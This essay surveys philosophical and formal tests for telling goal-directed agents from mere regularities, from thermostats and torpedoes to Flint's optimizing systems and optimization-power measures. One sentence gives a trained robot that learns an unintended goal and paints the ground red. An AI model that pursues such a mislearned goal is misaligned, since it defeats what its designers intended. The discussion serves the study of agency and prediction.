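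In selection endorsement, U depends only on the option. In *control endorsement*, which is Demski's formal version of the intentional stance, U can also depend on the state of the world, written ω. If Alice picks whatever has the highest expected value, the condition becomes

a = argmaxₓ E₁[U(ω, x) | "C₂ = a"]

where E₁ is Alice's expectation and argmaxₓ means the option x that makes it largest. In the cave, let U be 1 for an exit that leads on and 0 for a dead end. Given that the guide took the third exit, that exit has an expected value of 1 and the others have 0, so the visitor would follow him. Given that the man drawing lots took the third exit, all four exits still have an expected value of 1/4, and the visitor has no reason to follow.

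The two definitions correspond to the two kinds of ignorance. Someone who would copy a competent solver's answer to DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is making up for not having worked it out, since whether the answer is correct depends only on the digits. Following the guide instead makes up for not knowing the cave.

Endorsement does not imply that the agent will succeed. Suppose the guide picks the right exit only 40% of the time, and each of the other three exits is right 20% of the time. The visitor should still follow him in all ten chambers, but the party's chance of getting out is 0.4^10, about 1 in 9,500. To predict the outcome, the visitor needs to know how often the guide is right, as well as that no other choice would be better.

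### Trusting an imperfect expert

Belief endorsement requires Alice to adopt Bob's exact probability, which is often too strict. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that principles of this type become inconsistent when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain that he deserves to be trusted. A commenter on Demski's post suggested using a condition called total trust instead. Roughly, Alice totally trusts Bob if she would let him make all her decisions, provided he had her preferences.

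*Local Trust*, a post on the same idea, describes an adviser who is overconfident when she is 75% sure but still worth delegating to. To see how this can happen, suppose an islander gives the morning ferry a 10%, 75% or 95% chance of sailing, each on a third of days, and it actually sails on 10%, 70% and 95% of those days. A visitor who knows this should not adopt her 75%. Now someone offers him, every day, a ticket that costs 72p and pays £1 if the ferry sails. On his own he would never buy it, because the ferry sails on only about 58% of days. If the islander decides for him, she buys it whenever she is at 75% or 95%, and his average gain per day is

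(0.70 − 0.72 + 0.95 − 0.72) / 3 = 0.07

or 7p. He loses a little on the days when she is overconfident and gains much more on the others. At any other price he would also do at least as well by leaving the decision to her.

How much to trust one expert can depend on who else is giving advice. Demski proposed ranking agents by asking whether Alice would still follow one of them after learning what another had chosen. He expected the ranking to be transitive, but a commenter found a counterexample. Alice has to guess how a hidden coin landed. Yves and Zoe have both seen it, but Yves reports it wrongly a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred. Xavier reports only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Zoe over Yves, and Yves over Xavier, because Xavier's report alone tells her nothing about the coin. But if Xavier reports that Zoe is wrong, Alice should guess the opposite of what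 Zoe says.

Another commenter objected that Alice can recognize only agents at least as good as herself. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, though he is clearly trying to win. Demski's answer is to judge Bob from the viewpoint of someone with less information or less time to think. That makes sense as a way to detect agents, but the definition loses some of its appeal if Alice can't use her actual beliefs. The weakness matters less for forecasting, because Alice can predict that Bob will beat a beginner even if she would have played every move differently.

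### Does more intelligence mean less predictability?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's Principle into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. They could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof applies to specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

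Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose a general trade-off between a system's intelligence and its predictability. The cave is a counterexample if "more intelligent" means better at finding the way out. Suppose a guide's accuracy in each chamber rises from 25% to 100%. Someone with a map, who expects him to take the right exit, at first predicts a quarter of his choices and then all of them. The visitor without a map still predicts only a quarter. For both observers, the chance of the outcome rises from one in a million to certainty. Whether skill makes the actions harder to predict depends on what the observer knows.

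Their objection to relying on goals is harder to answer. It concerns how the observer knows an AI system's utility function. They consider three views of what such a function is. If it summarizes what the system tends to do, using it to predict what the system will do is circular. If the system learned it in training, the observer can't be sure what the system learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may start painting the ground red once it has access to paint. If engineers built it in, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing it would solve the problem, but they think the most promising AI systems have no built-in utility function. The objection applies only to the premise that the agent pursues S. It casts doubt on whether the visitor knows that the guide wants to get him out, but it doesn't challenge the inference from that goal and the guide's competence to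 a safe return.

They also argue that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty. If a simple procedure could predict whether its behaviour would be safe, the system could run that procedure on itself and skip the deliberation, which they consider impossible. This argument is weaker against forecasts like "Kasparov will win". Before a game against a beginner, Kasparov can be confident that he will win, but he still has to find the moves. The argument is stronger when the agent is deliberating about the goal itself. A guide who is deciding whether to take the party out or rob it can't be certain in advance what he will decide, and the visitor should be less sure of it too.

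### When the gap closes

Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty can break down in a domain that is simple and closed enough for the observer to already know the best play. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. A novice watches an expert go first and win every time, taking different numbers of matches along the way. The expert always leaves a multiple of four. He first takes one match to leave 20, and then whenever his opponent takes k, he takes 4 − k. An observer who learns this method can predict each of the expert's moves as well as the result, and could win the game himself.

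Even in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, an observer may not know which opening move an expert will choose, because several lead to a draw with good play. This differs from a weak player's uncertainty about Kasparov's moves, because the observer knows that any of those openings is good enough to draw.

Most cases fall between the guide and the game with matches. In *Vingean Agency*, Demski describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows and more to an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely. Bob moves along it by learning more about the world or by getting better at working out the consequences of what he knows. *Relative Abstracted Agency* places forecasting methods on a similar scale, from relying mainly on the target's goals to simulating the target. An amateur who predicts the result of a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen or the program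 Stockfish is at the goal end of that scale.

The theory is still incomplete. Researchers have built mathematical agents that can reason about agents like themselves, but these rely on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that look ahead to the output of any computation. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, such results don't explain how to trust an agent whose future actions one can't work out in detail.

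Even an observer who could predict the steps may choose not to. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, so he could in principle follow their progress across the kitchen, but he usually finds it easier to assume they will get to the food.

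## Telling a goal from an ordinary regularity

Many processes reach a predictable outcome by an unpredictable path without having a goal. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether gravity was a genius for getting a pinball into the hole at the bottom. A ball dropped into a bowl also settles at the bottom, wherever it lands. A thousand tosses of a fair coin give between 450 and 550 heads more than 99.8% of the time.

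According to Fermat's principle, a ray of light that travels from one point to another takes a path of stationary travel time, which means that tiny changes to the path make almost no difference to the time. This is usually the quickest path. The principle describes only rays that reach the second point, so it doesn't show that light aims for a destination. Suppose someone points a torch into a pond at an angle, so that the beam bends at the surface and hits a coin at the bottom. If he drains the pond and leaves the torch where it was, the beam no longer bends and misses the coin.

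The other examples also look less like goals once something interferes. Suppose the first 100 of the thousand tosses all come up tails. A process that aimed at half heads would make up the shortfall by producing 500 heads in the remaining 900 tosses. The coin will give about 450, regardless of how the first 100 landed. If someone tapes over the hole in the pinball machine, the ball stops on the tape, whereas the friend driving to the airport finds another bridge when the police close the first.

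Another reader suggested a difference based on what the observer has to know. Someone who knows the chance of each bounce can prove that the pinball will reach the hole, but having a probability for each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win. Similarly, a machine that drew its bounces at random from the right probabilities would still drop the ball in the hole, whereas the random copy of an expert need not win. But a test for goals has to be about the system itself, and the result of this one changes with the observer's knowledge. Someone who played as well as Kasparov could make a good random copy of him too, and Kasparov would still be trying to win.

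### A thermostat and a plain heater

Richard, the reader who brought up the thermostat, found such predictions unsurprising because a control system adjusts its actions to produce the result. People have built control systems since antiquity. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a steady flow to keep time. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a nearly empty one, so he kept the level constant in much the same way as a modern toilet refills its cistern.

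To see what a thermostat adds, compare two identical rooms that each lose 100 watts for every degree by which they are warmer than the air outside. One has a heater that always gives 1,500 watts. The other has a thermostat set to 20°C, which controls heating of up to 3,000 watts. Once the temperatures settle, they are:

| Outside | Room with the fixed heater | Average heating with the thermostat | Room with the thermostat |
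|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 25°C | 1,000 W | 20°C |
| 5°C | 20°C | 1,500 W | 20°C |
| −5°C | 10°C | 2,500 W | 20°C |
| −15°C | 0°C | 3,000 W | 15°C |

Suppose one room has a heater with a fixed output and another has a thermostat set to 20°C. When it is 5°C outside, both rooms are at 20°C, so someone who saw them only in that weather could not tell from their temperatures which had the thermostat. In other weather, the first room's temperature rises and falls with the temperature outside, while the thermostat keeps the second room at 20°C until its heating reaches its limit.

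A disturbance inside the room is a weaker test. Suppose it is 5°C outside and the room has the fixed heater. Somebody opens a window until the room cools to 12°C, then closes it. The room then loses only 700 watts while the heater still gives 1,500, so the room warms back to 20°C. Returning to the same temperature after a disturbance therefore doesn't show that anything is controlling the temperature.

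Richard also thought that an observer can recognize a control system in a black box because the result stays the same while the actions vary. This isn't quite enough, because the ball in the bowl also meets this test. The side of the bowl pushes it left when it is on the right and right when it is on the left, and it always ends up in the middle.

### Negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to identify purpose from an object's behaviour, regardless of what the object is made of. They call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. They first exclude passive behaviour, in which the object is not the source of the energy, such as the flight of a thrown stone. A ball rolling down the side of a bowl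 is also passive in this sense.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that only some machines have a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun can be used for a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because it steers by its error, the gap between where it is heading and where the target is. Steering that reduces this error is *negative feedback*.

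Suppose the target is 10 degrees off the torpedo's course, and each correction turns the torpedo by half the remaining error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo ends up 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and the error keeps growing until the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. He is clearly trying to drink, so feedback can show what someone is aiming at even when we shouldn't predict that he will succeed.

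Some purposeful behaviour has no feedback while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, since the snake received a signal from the frog before striking. Similarly, the hired driver with a printed list of turns uses feedback to stay in his lane, but all his information about the destination was on the list before he set off. Neither can adjust to a change after starting, so the snake misses if the frog jumps, as does the driver if the bridge closes.

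Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. The paper counts any change of an object in relation to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object is behaving if things move around it. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. This omission is serious because a firework that burns its own fuel and lands in a pond has reached a definite position in relation to the pond, and the word "correlation" doesn't rule out that it was aiming there.

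Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and they see no important difference for the analysis of its behaviour between a human driver and a mechanism with sensors. But this shows only that machines can meet the same test as people. An observer still has to say which final condition is the goal, and Taylor suspected that people who do this for a machine quietly rely on what its makers or users want. Feedback helps the observer identify the goal. If the firework had corrected its course whenever the wind blew it away from the pond, the pond would be a reasonable guess at its goal.

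### The same end by different routes

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared the attraction of iron filings to a magnet with Romeo's attraction to Juliet. The filings stay pressed against a card placed between them and the magnet, while Romeo soon climbs a wall built between him and Juliet or finds a way around it.

In the middle of the twentieth century, R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel each tried to turn this kind of observation into a definition. The philosopher Thomas Simon groups them as writers who analysed goal-direction in terms that don't mention goals.

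Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) calls this *plasticity*. A system is plastic with respect to an end if it can reach that end under more than one set of conditions, by different chains of events. The variancy is the class of all conditions under which it would reach the end. For the thermostat in the table, the variancy covers outside temperatures from −10°C, where the heating runs all the time, to 20°C, where it stays off. The prediction for tomorrow is safe if tomorrow's outside temperature is sure to stay within that range. An engineer can work out the range from the power of the heating and the heat loss of the room, and a tenant can learn it from past winters. Braithwaite thought that talk of goals is most useful to someone like the tenant, who knows from experience that the system copes with a range of conditions but could not deduce this from causal laws. The passenger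 on the way to the airport is in the same position.

The ball in the bowl also passes the test of plasticity, though. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, by a different path each time, and if someone tilts the bowl slightly, it rolls to the new lowest point. The pinball passes this test for the same reason.

Sommerhoff's *directive correlation*, from *Analytical Biology* (1950), is stricter. It requires that the system's response match its circumstances, and that they match because both depend on something earlier. To stay at 20°C, the room needs 1,000 watts on a mild day of 10°C and 2,500 on a cold day of −5°C. If the heating gave 1,000 watts on the cold day, the room would settle at 5°C, and if it gave 2,500 on the mild day, the room would reach 35°C. The outside temperature produces the match because it determines both how much heat the room loses and, through the thermometer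 on the wall, how much the heating supplies. Sommerhoff calls such a common cause a coenetic variable. The fixed heater doesn't meet the requirement, since only the heat loss changes with the weather.

The guide in the cave works the same way. The layout of the tunnels determines which exit is right, and it also determines which exit he takes, through what he has learned. The ball is different because its position determines which way the bowl pushes it, but the push doesn't have to match any separate circumstance.

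Nagel combined plasticity with *persistence*, meaning that the system keeps to its goal by changing what it does when something disturbs it. In *Teleology Revisited* (1977) he discusses the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water when there is too much and the tissues release it when there is too little. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a disturbance, so Nagel added that the variables involved must be independent. Apart from the way the system is organized, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. The ball fails this condition because its position determines the force on it, given gravity and the shape of the bowl, whereas the amount of water in the blood doesn't by itself determine what the kidneys are doing.

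This condition is hard to apply. In a room with a working thermostat, the temperature determines whether the heating is on, just as the ball's position determines the force on it. Nagel can answer that someone could cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater and leave the room and heater intact. But someone could also take the bowl to a space station, where no force would push the ball back. To exclude the ball, Nagel has to count the wire as part of how the thermostat is organized and gravity as a law of nature that applies anyway. That seems right, but it requires deciding where the system ends, and observers can disagree about that.

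### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) leaves out the organization and looks at where the whole system goes. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up another the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because a small push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

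One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess x down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is

4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4. The program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its guess, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 in the computer's memory while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give the wrong answer after this sort of interference.

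The code Flint gives finds the positive square root of 2 only from some first guesses, although he writes that any number will do. From −1 it goes to −1.414, the other square root. From 0 it stops at once, because the slope there is zero. From 23 it jumps to about −25.5, then to about 40, and gets further away with every step. The example still works, but its basin is narrower than he thought, and he says himself that every basin has limits.

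On this definition, the ball in the valley is an optimizing system. Flint accepts that and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier in the ball's way would stop it, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The ball and robot together can therefore withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. They are also more fragile in one respect, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

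He also asks how easily someone could give the system a different target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to get the ball there. This test separates the cases better than the definition does. You can turn the thermostat's dial or ask the friend to drive to the railway station instead, but the bowl has no similar control.

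In a review that appears with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer objects that the definition describes any attractor, meaning a set of states towards which a system tends to move from many starting points. The reviewer also thinks the part about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will still move towards the target. According to the reviewer, the definition leaves out learning, by which an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, runaway global warming counts as optimizing for heat.

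Flint had said that his concept is very close to that of an attractor, and he doesn't claim that every optimizing system is an agent. He counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. So the review is a good reason not to use his definition as a test for goals, but it doesn't refute the definition. The point about redundancy depends on what the system's state includes. If it includes only the room's temperature, the fixed heater passes Flint's test in steady weather, since the room returns to 20°C after someone opens the window. If it also includes the weather, the room with the fixed heater goes to 20°C on some days and 10°C on others, while the room with the thermostat goes to 20°C on nearly all days.

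The choice of target also matters. A satellite in low orbit doesn't tend to return to a particular orbit, but thin air slows it until it falls. If the target is "scrap on the Earth's surface", the satellite passes the test, as the ball in the valley does.

#### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan proposed a bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions based only on how special the outcome is. The cap keeps water molecules in a very small set of the arrangements they could take if they were free to leave the bottle, but it would be absurd to conclude that this is the cap's goal. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and merely stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone takes a molecule out, it has no tendency to go back in.

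A reader of the essay then imagined a cap that lets water in but not out, in a sealed room with moist air. Eventually every water molecule in the air would hit the cap and end up in the bottle. This cap would pass Flint's test, though it doesn't seem to have a goal any more than the first cap did. So his reply works for ordinary caps only because they are bad at collecting water. Feedback and directive correlation exclude both caps, because neither changes what it does when circumstances change.

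Filan also asked whether a person's liver is trying to earn money, since the person will stop earning it if the liver fails. Flint answered that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system that needs the liver, but that we shouldn't expect to find one part that does the optimizing. He compared the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A forecaster needs to know only that the person's income depends on the liver, not which part is pursuing the goal.

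### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Thermostat | Ball in a bowl | Friend driving to the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Passes | Fails: passive, and no signal guides it | Passes |
| Plasticity | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Directive correlation | Passes | Fails: nothing separate to match | Passes |
| Persistence with independent variables | Passes | Fails, if gravity counts as a law and not as part of the system | Passes |
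| Flint's definition | Passes | Passes, to a weak degree | Passes |

The tests give different results only for the ball, and the difference is more about whether to call its behaviour goal-directed than about what it will do. Everyone expects the ball to reach the bottom but not to climb over a barrier. The table also shows that none of these tests separates the thermostat from the friend. The thermostat can only turn the heating on and off, and if the boiler breaks, it will keep signalling for heat. The friend can change his route, borrow a car or ring for a taxi. Anyone who wants to say that the friend has a goal and the thermostat doesn't needs either a threshold for how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome or another test, such as whether the goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour than the mechanism does.

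### Scheffler's objections

All these definitions start from systems that reach their goals. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that many goals are never reached. If a torpedo misses its target, there is no final condition in which it correlates with the target, so by the 1943 paper's wording it seems to have had no purpose. The obvious reply is that the torpedo had a purpose because it would have hit the target in many other conditions, such as a weaker current. The thermostat that leaves the room at 15°C on the coldest night counts as having a goal for the same reason.

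This reply does not cover impossible goals. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible, so Hobbes could not have succeeded under any conditions. But he certainly had the goal, and an observer could have seen this because he kept producing new constructions when other mathematicians found fault with the old ones.

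Scheffler's next objection concerns goals whose object doesn't exist. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole that has no mouse in it. It can't be steering by signals from the mouse, or stand in any relation to it. Braithwaite's definition handles this case better than the 1943 definition, since the cat would catch a mouse if there were one. Another answer is to put the goal inside the cat, as a programmer can store a goal in a software agent, so that the cat is looking for a mouse whether or not there is one. But then behaviour alone no longer settles what the cat's goal is, and Rosenblueth and his colleagues had wanted to avoid looking inside.

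The third objection is that a system can be plastic with respect to several ends at once. Someone who keeps his house at 20°C also keeps his pipes from freezing and adds to the gas company's income, whatever the weather. Plasticity doesn't show which of these the thermostat is for. An observer can sometimes find out by changing one condition at a time. If he drains the pipes and the heating still comes on at 19°C, its goal wasn't to protect the pipes. If the gas price falls by half and the heating doesn't run any longer, its goal wasn't a fixed income for the gas company. But some outcomes always occur together. Keeping the room at 20°C also keeps the mercury in a wall thermometer at the mark for 20, and as long as the thermometer works, no change in the weather will show which is the goal. On Larry Wright's account, the goal would be the result that explains why the behaviour occurs. Someone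 who only wants to predict the temperature can assume either goal, because the forecasts are the same.

### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, agrees with Nagel that persistence and plasticity are the signs of a goal-directed system. In *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012) and later work with Gunnar Babcock, he argues that a system has these properties because it sits inside something larger that guides it, which he calls a field. A bacterium that swims towards food is inside a cloud of dissolved nutrients that is thicker near the source. If a current carries the bacterium off course, it is still inside the cloud, and the change in concentration as it swims still guides it towards the food. The torpedo can follow the sound of a ship's engines in the same way, because the sound fills the water all round the ship.

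This explains why such systems recover from mistakes inside the field but not beyond its edge. A forecaster who knows how far the nutrients have spread can say from which starting points the bacterium will find the food, even if they know little about its internal workings. The same account explains how a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. A torpedo that runs out of fuel halfway was still directed at the ship, because it was following the ship's sound.

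The ball is again a problem for this account. Gravity and the bowl are larger than the ball and guide it to the bottom from anywhere inside, so the ball counts as at least slightly goal-directed. McShea can accept this, since he thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees and a ball has very little freedom to do anything but roll downhill. The account fits the thermostat less well, because whether the thermostat turns the heating on depends on how the temperature of the surrounding air compares with a setting on the thermostat's own dial.

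People are the hardest case for a theory of outside guidance. The friend driving to the airport isn't following a smell or a sound, and the streets don't determine his destination, since he could have used them to reach the railway station if the passenger had asked. McShea treats a person's wants as the larger field that directs their particular thoughts and movements, so the field is inside the person. This keeps the theory general but loses much of its advantage for prediction, because a biologist can measure the nutrients around a bacterium, while a passenger who doesn't know the destination would have to infer it from the driver.

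## Measuring how much a goal predicts

Someone who knows that a car is heading for the airport can predict more than someone who knows only that it is heading for a place with parking. Measuring the difference requires a way to count the outcomes that each goal rules out.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky proposes one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The observer ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preference ordering, counts those at least as good as the one the agent reached, and divides by the number of possible outcomes. *Optimization power* is the negative logarithm of that share, to base 2:

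optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

Suppose a car could end its trip at any of 1,024 places in a city, all equally likely if nobody were choosing. The passenger ranks them by how soon he could reach his flight from each, with the airport first. If the car stops at the eighth-best place, the share of places at least as good is 8/1,024, or 1/128, so the optimization power is 7 bits. Each extra bit halves the share. The optimization power is 10 bits for the airport, 1 bit for the 512th place, and 0 bits for the last place. Likewise, the guide who finds the one way out of the cave among 1,048,576 routes exerts 20 bits.

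A car that stopped at random would still score about 1.4 bits on average, but would score 7 bits or more only one time in 128.

The score doesn't depend on how hard the outcome was to reach. A commenter under the essay compared two optimizers that each seek the highest point in their landscape. One climbs the only hill, and the other finds the highest of many hills. If both summits are equally small parts of their landscapes, the scores are equal, though finding the highest of many hills seems to take more power. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't trying to measure effort, since a search that is slow for one mind may be quick for another. Someone who wants to predict only the outcome doesn't need to measure effort either.

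### When a goal shortens the description

Any particular sequence of thirty fair coin tosses has less than one chance in a billion of occurring. If an observer sees the tosses and then says that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's remedy is to also count the bits needed to state the goal. Specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, so the observer saves none. He should attribute a goal to an agent only if stating the goal and the agent's competence, and then using them to describe his observations, takes fewer bits in total than describing the observations alone. This is a version of Occam's razor known as minimum message length.

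Suppose a passenger records where a car's rides end. Specifying one of 1,024 possible destinations takes 10 bits per ride. The hypothesis "a competent driver heading for the airport" takes 25 bits, but the passenger has to state it only once. Ten of those bits specify the airport, and the other 15 encode that a driver is heading there and how reliable he is. If every ride ends at the airport, the plain record takes 20 bits after two rides and 30 after three, so the hypothesis gives a shorter description from the third ride on.

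An unreliable driver makes the hypothesis less useful. If he reaches the airport only 60% of the time, the passenger still needs about 5 bits a ride, on average, to record which rides failed and where they ended. The hypothesis then saves bits overall only from the fifth ride on.

The goal also has to do better than every description that leaves it out. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. Similarly, we could say that the car always makes the same turns. With three choices at each of 12 junctions, a list of turns takes 12 × log₂ 3, or about 19 bits, and anyone with a map can work out where it leads. One list is enough if the car always starts from the same place, but if each ride starts somewhere new, the passenger has to write a new list each time because the old one leads to the wrong place.

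| Rides | Naming each destination | List of turns, same start | List of turns, new start each time | Competent driver heading for the airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 19 bits | 19 bits | 25 bits |
| 2 | 20 bits | 19 bits | 38 bits | 25 bits |
| 3 | 30 bits | 19 bits | 57 bits | 25 bits |
| 10 | 100 bits | 19 bits | 190 bits | 25 bits |

When the starting point is fixed, the list of turns always has a shorter description than the goal and predicts the route equally well. When the starting point changes, the description of the turns is longer than even a list of the individual destinations.

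The rule "every ride ends at the airport" is shorter than a description of the driver's goal, and it also holds when the starting place changes. It might take 12 bits, 10 to name the airport and 2 to say "every ride". If the record holds only destinations, the passenger should prefer this rule, just as he should say that the coin always comes up heads. The driver's goal becomes useful when the record also includes the routes. Suppose that 512 routes lead to the airport from each starting place, but a competent driver would consider only 8 of them. To say which route the car took, the passenger needs 9 bits a ride with the rule but only 3 with the goal. After *n* rides the totals are 12 + 9*n* bits with the rule and 25 + 3*n* with the goal, so the goal gives the shorter description from the third ride onward (34 bits against 39).

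Yudkowsky's general rule is that describing a system by its goal works better than describing its mechanism when an observer can disturb the system enough that his forecast of its steps fails but his forecast of a narrow outcome still holds. Whether a better description is available also depends on the observer. A mind that could calculate what a driver's brain will do, as an engineer calculates a machine's movements, would not need to mention the driver's goal.

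### What would have happened without the agent

Reaching the airport is worth 10 bits only if all 1,024 places were equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a baseline distribution P₀, which gives the probabilities the observer would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action:

optimization power = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good)

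The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. If the baseline is an ordinary taxi ride, and one ride in eight in the city ends at the airport, the arrival is worth 3 bits. If the baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction, and such a car has one chance in 1,048,576 of getting there before the flight leaves, the same arrival is worth 20 bits. A passenger who wants to know how much he learns from hearing the driver's goal should use the first baseline, because he already knew he was in a taxi.

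Demski objects that the observer must already have found the agent before he can construct the baseline. If the passenger used his honest beliefs about the drive, the arrival would count for almost nothing, because he is nearly certain that they will arrive. To get a baseline in which arriving is unlikely, he has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport while still remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski concludes that the measure can be used to check an agent we have already located, but not to find one. His own definition, endorsement, avoids the problem by using the observer's honest beliefs.

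The passenger can do this fairly easily by imagining a driver who doesn't care where he goes. It is much harder for a market, because if an economist imagines the market without its traders, there are no prices left to compare with the actual ones.

In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader complained that an agent counts as less of an optimizer the better we understand it, and that to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. Another reader replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, not how surprised the observer actually is. This answers the complaint, but it depends on the act of forgetting, which Demski finds hard to define. A third commenter thought the entire problem was finding the right baseline. Her example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

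The score can also mislead as evidence for a goal, because it uses the probability of doing at least as well rather than the probability of the exact outcome. Suppose the car stops at the eighth-best place, for 7 bits. A car without a driver would do at least that well one time in 128, but it would stop at that exact place only one time in 1,024. If a competent driver heading for the airport would stop there one time in 10,000, the stop is about ten times as likely without the driver, so it is evidence against him. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same point with an optimizer that would always achieve at least 100 bits, so that a result of 10 bits is evidence against it. He compared the mistake to the one behind p-values, which also use the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. If an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits,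 each extra bit would double the odds in its favour, and the score would work as evidence.

### Counting how much better an outcome is

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that by default an early arrival, a tight arrival and a missed flight are equally likely. A tight arrival then scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as an early one or barely better than a missed flight.

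*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers replacing the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, namely the part of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. But this score changes if someone adds 100 to every utility, which should make no difference because utilities have no natural zero. Measuring each utility from the worst outcome removes that problem and creates another. Put an early arrival at 10, a tight one at 9 and a missed flight at 0. Arriving early then scores

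−log₂(10/19) ≈ 0.93

Now add a fatal crash to the list, with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. The early arrival is now 1,010 above the worst outcome, the tight one 1,009 and the missed flight 1,000, so arriving early scores

−log₂(1,010/3,019) ≈ 1.58

The score has risen because of something that can't happen.

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth converts utilities into description lengths. He gives each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. In a code built for those probabilities, the number of bits needed to describe an outcome is a constant minus its utility, so maximizing expected utility also minimizes the average description length. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for the early arrival, the tight arrival and the missed flight, the lengths are 0.70, 1.70 and 3.70 bits.

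This translation is exact, but it doesn't measure optimization in a fixed unit. Doubling the utilities to 6, 4 and 0 leaves the preferences unchanged but increases the gap between a tight arrival and a missed flight from 2 bits to 4. The 2023 post ends with the search still open for a measure that uses utilities, ignores their scale and doesn't depend on an imaginary disaster.

### Agent or device?

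An observer can also test a goal by how well it predicts each action. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as a device, by how it responds to its inputs, or as an agent, by what it tries to achieve, and classify it by whichever description works better. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo takes a huge list of numbers to describe as a device, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Unlike tests based on feedback and plasticity, this test separates Go programs from thermostats.

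If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_a / (M_a + M_d)

where M_a is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent and M_d is their probability if it is a device. To calculate these, Orseau and colleagues used a small maze in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons.

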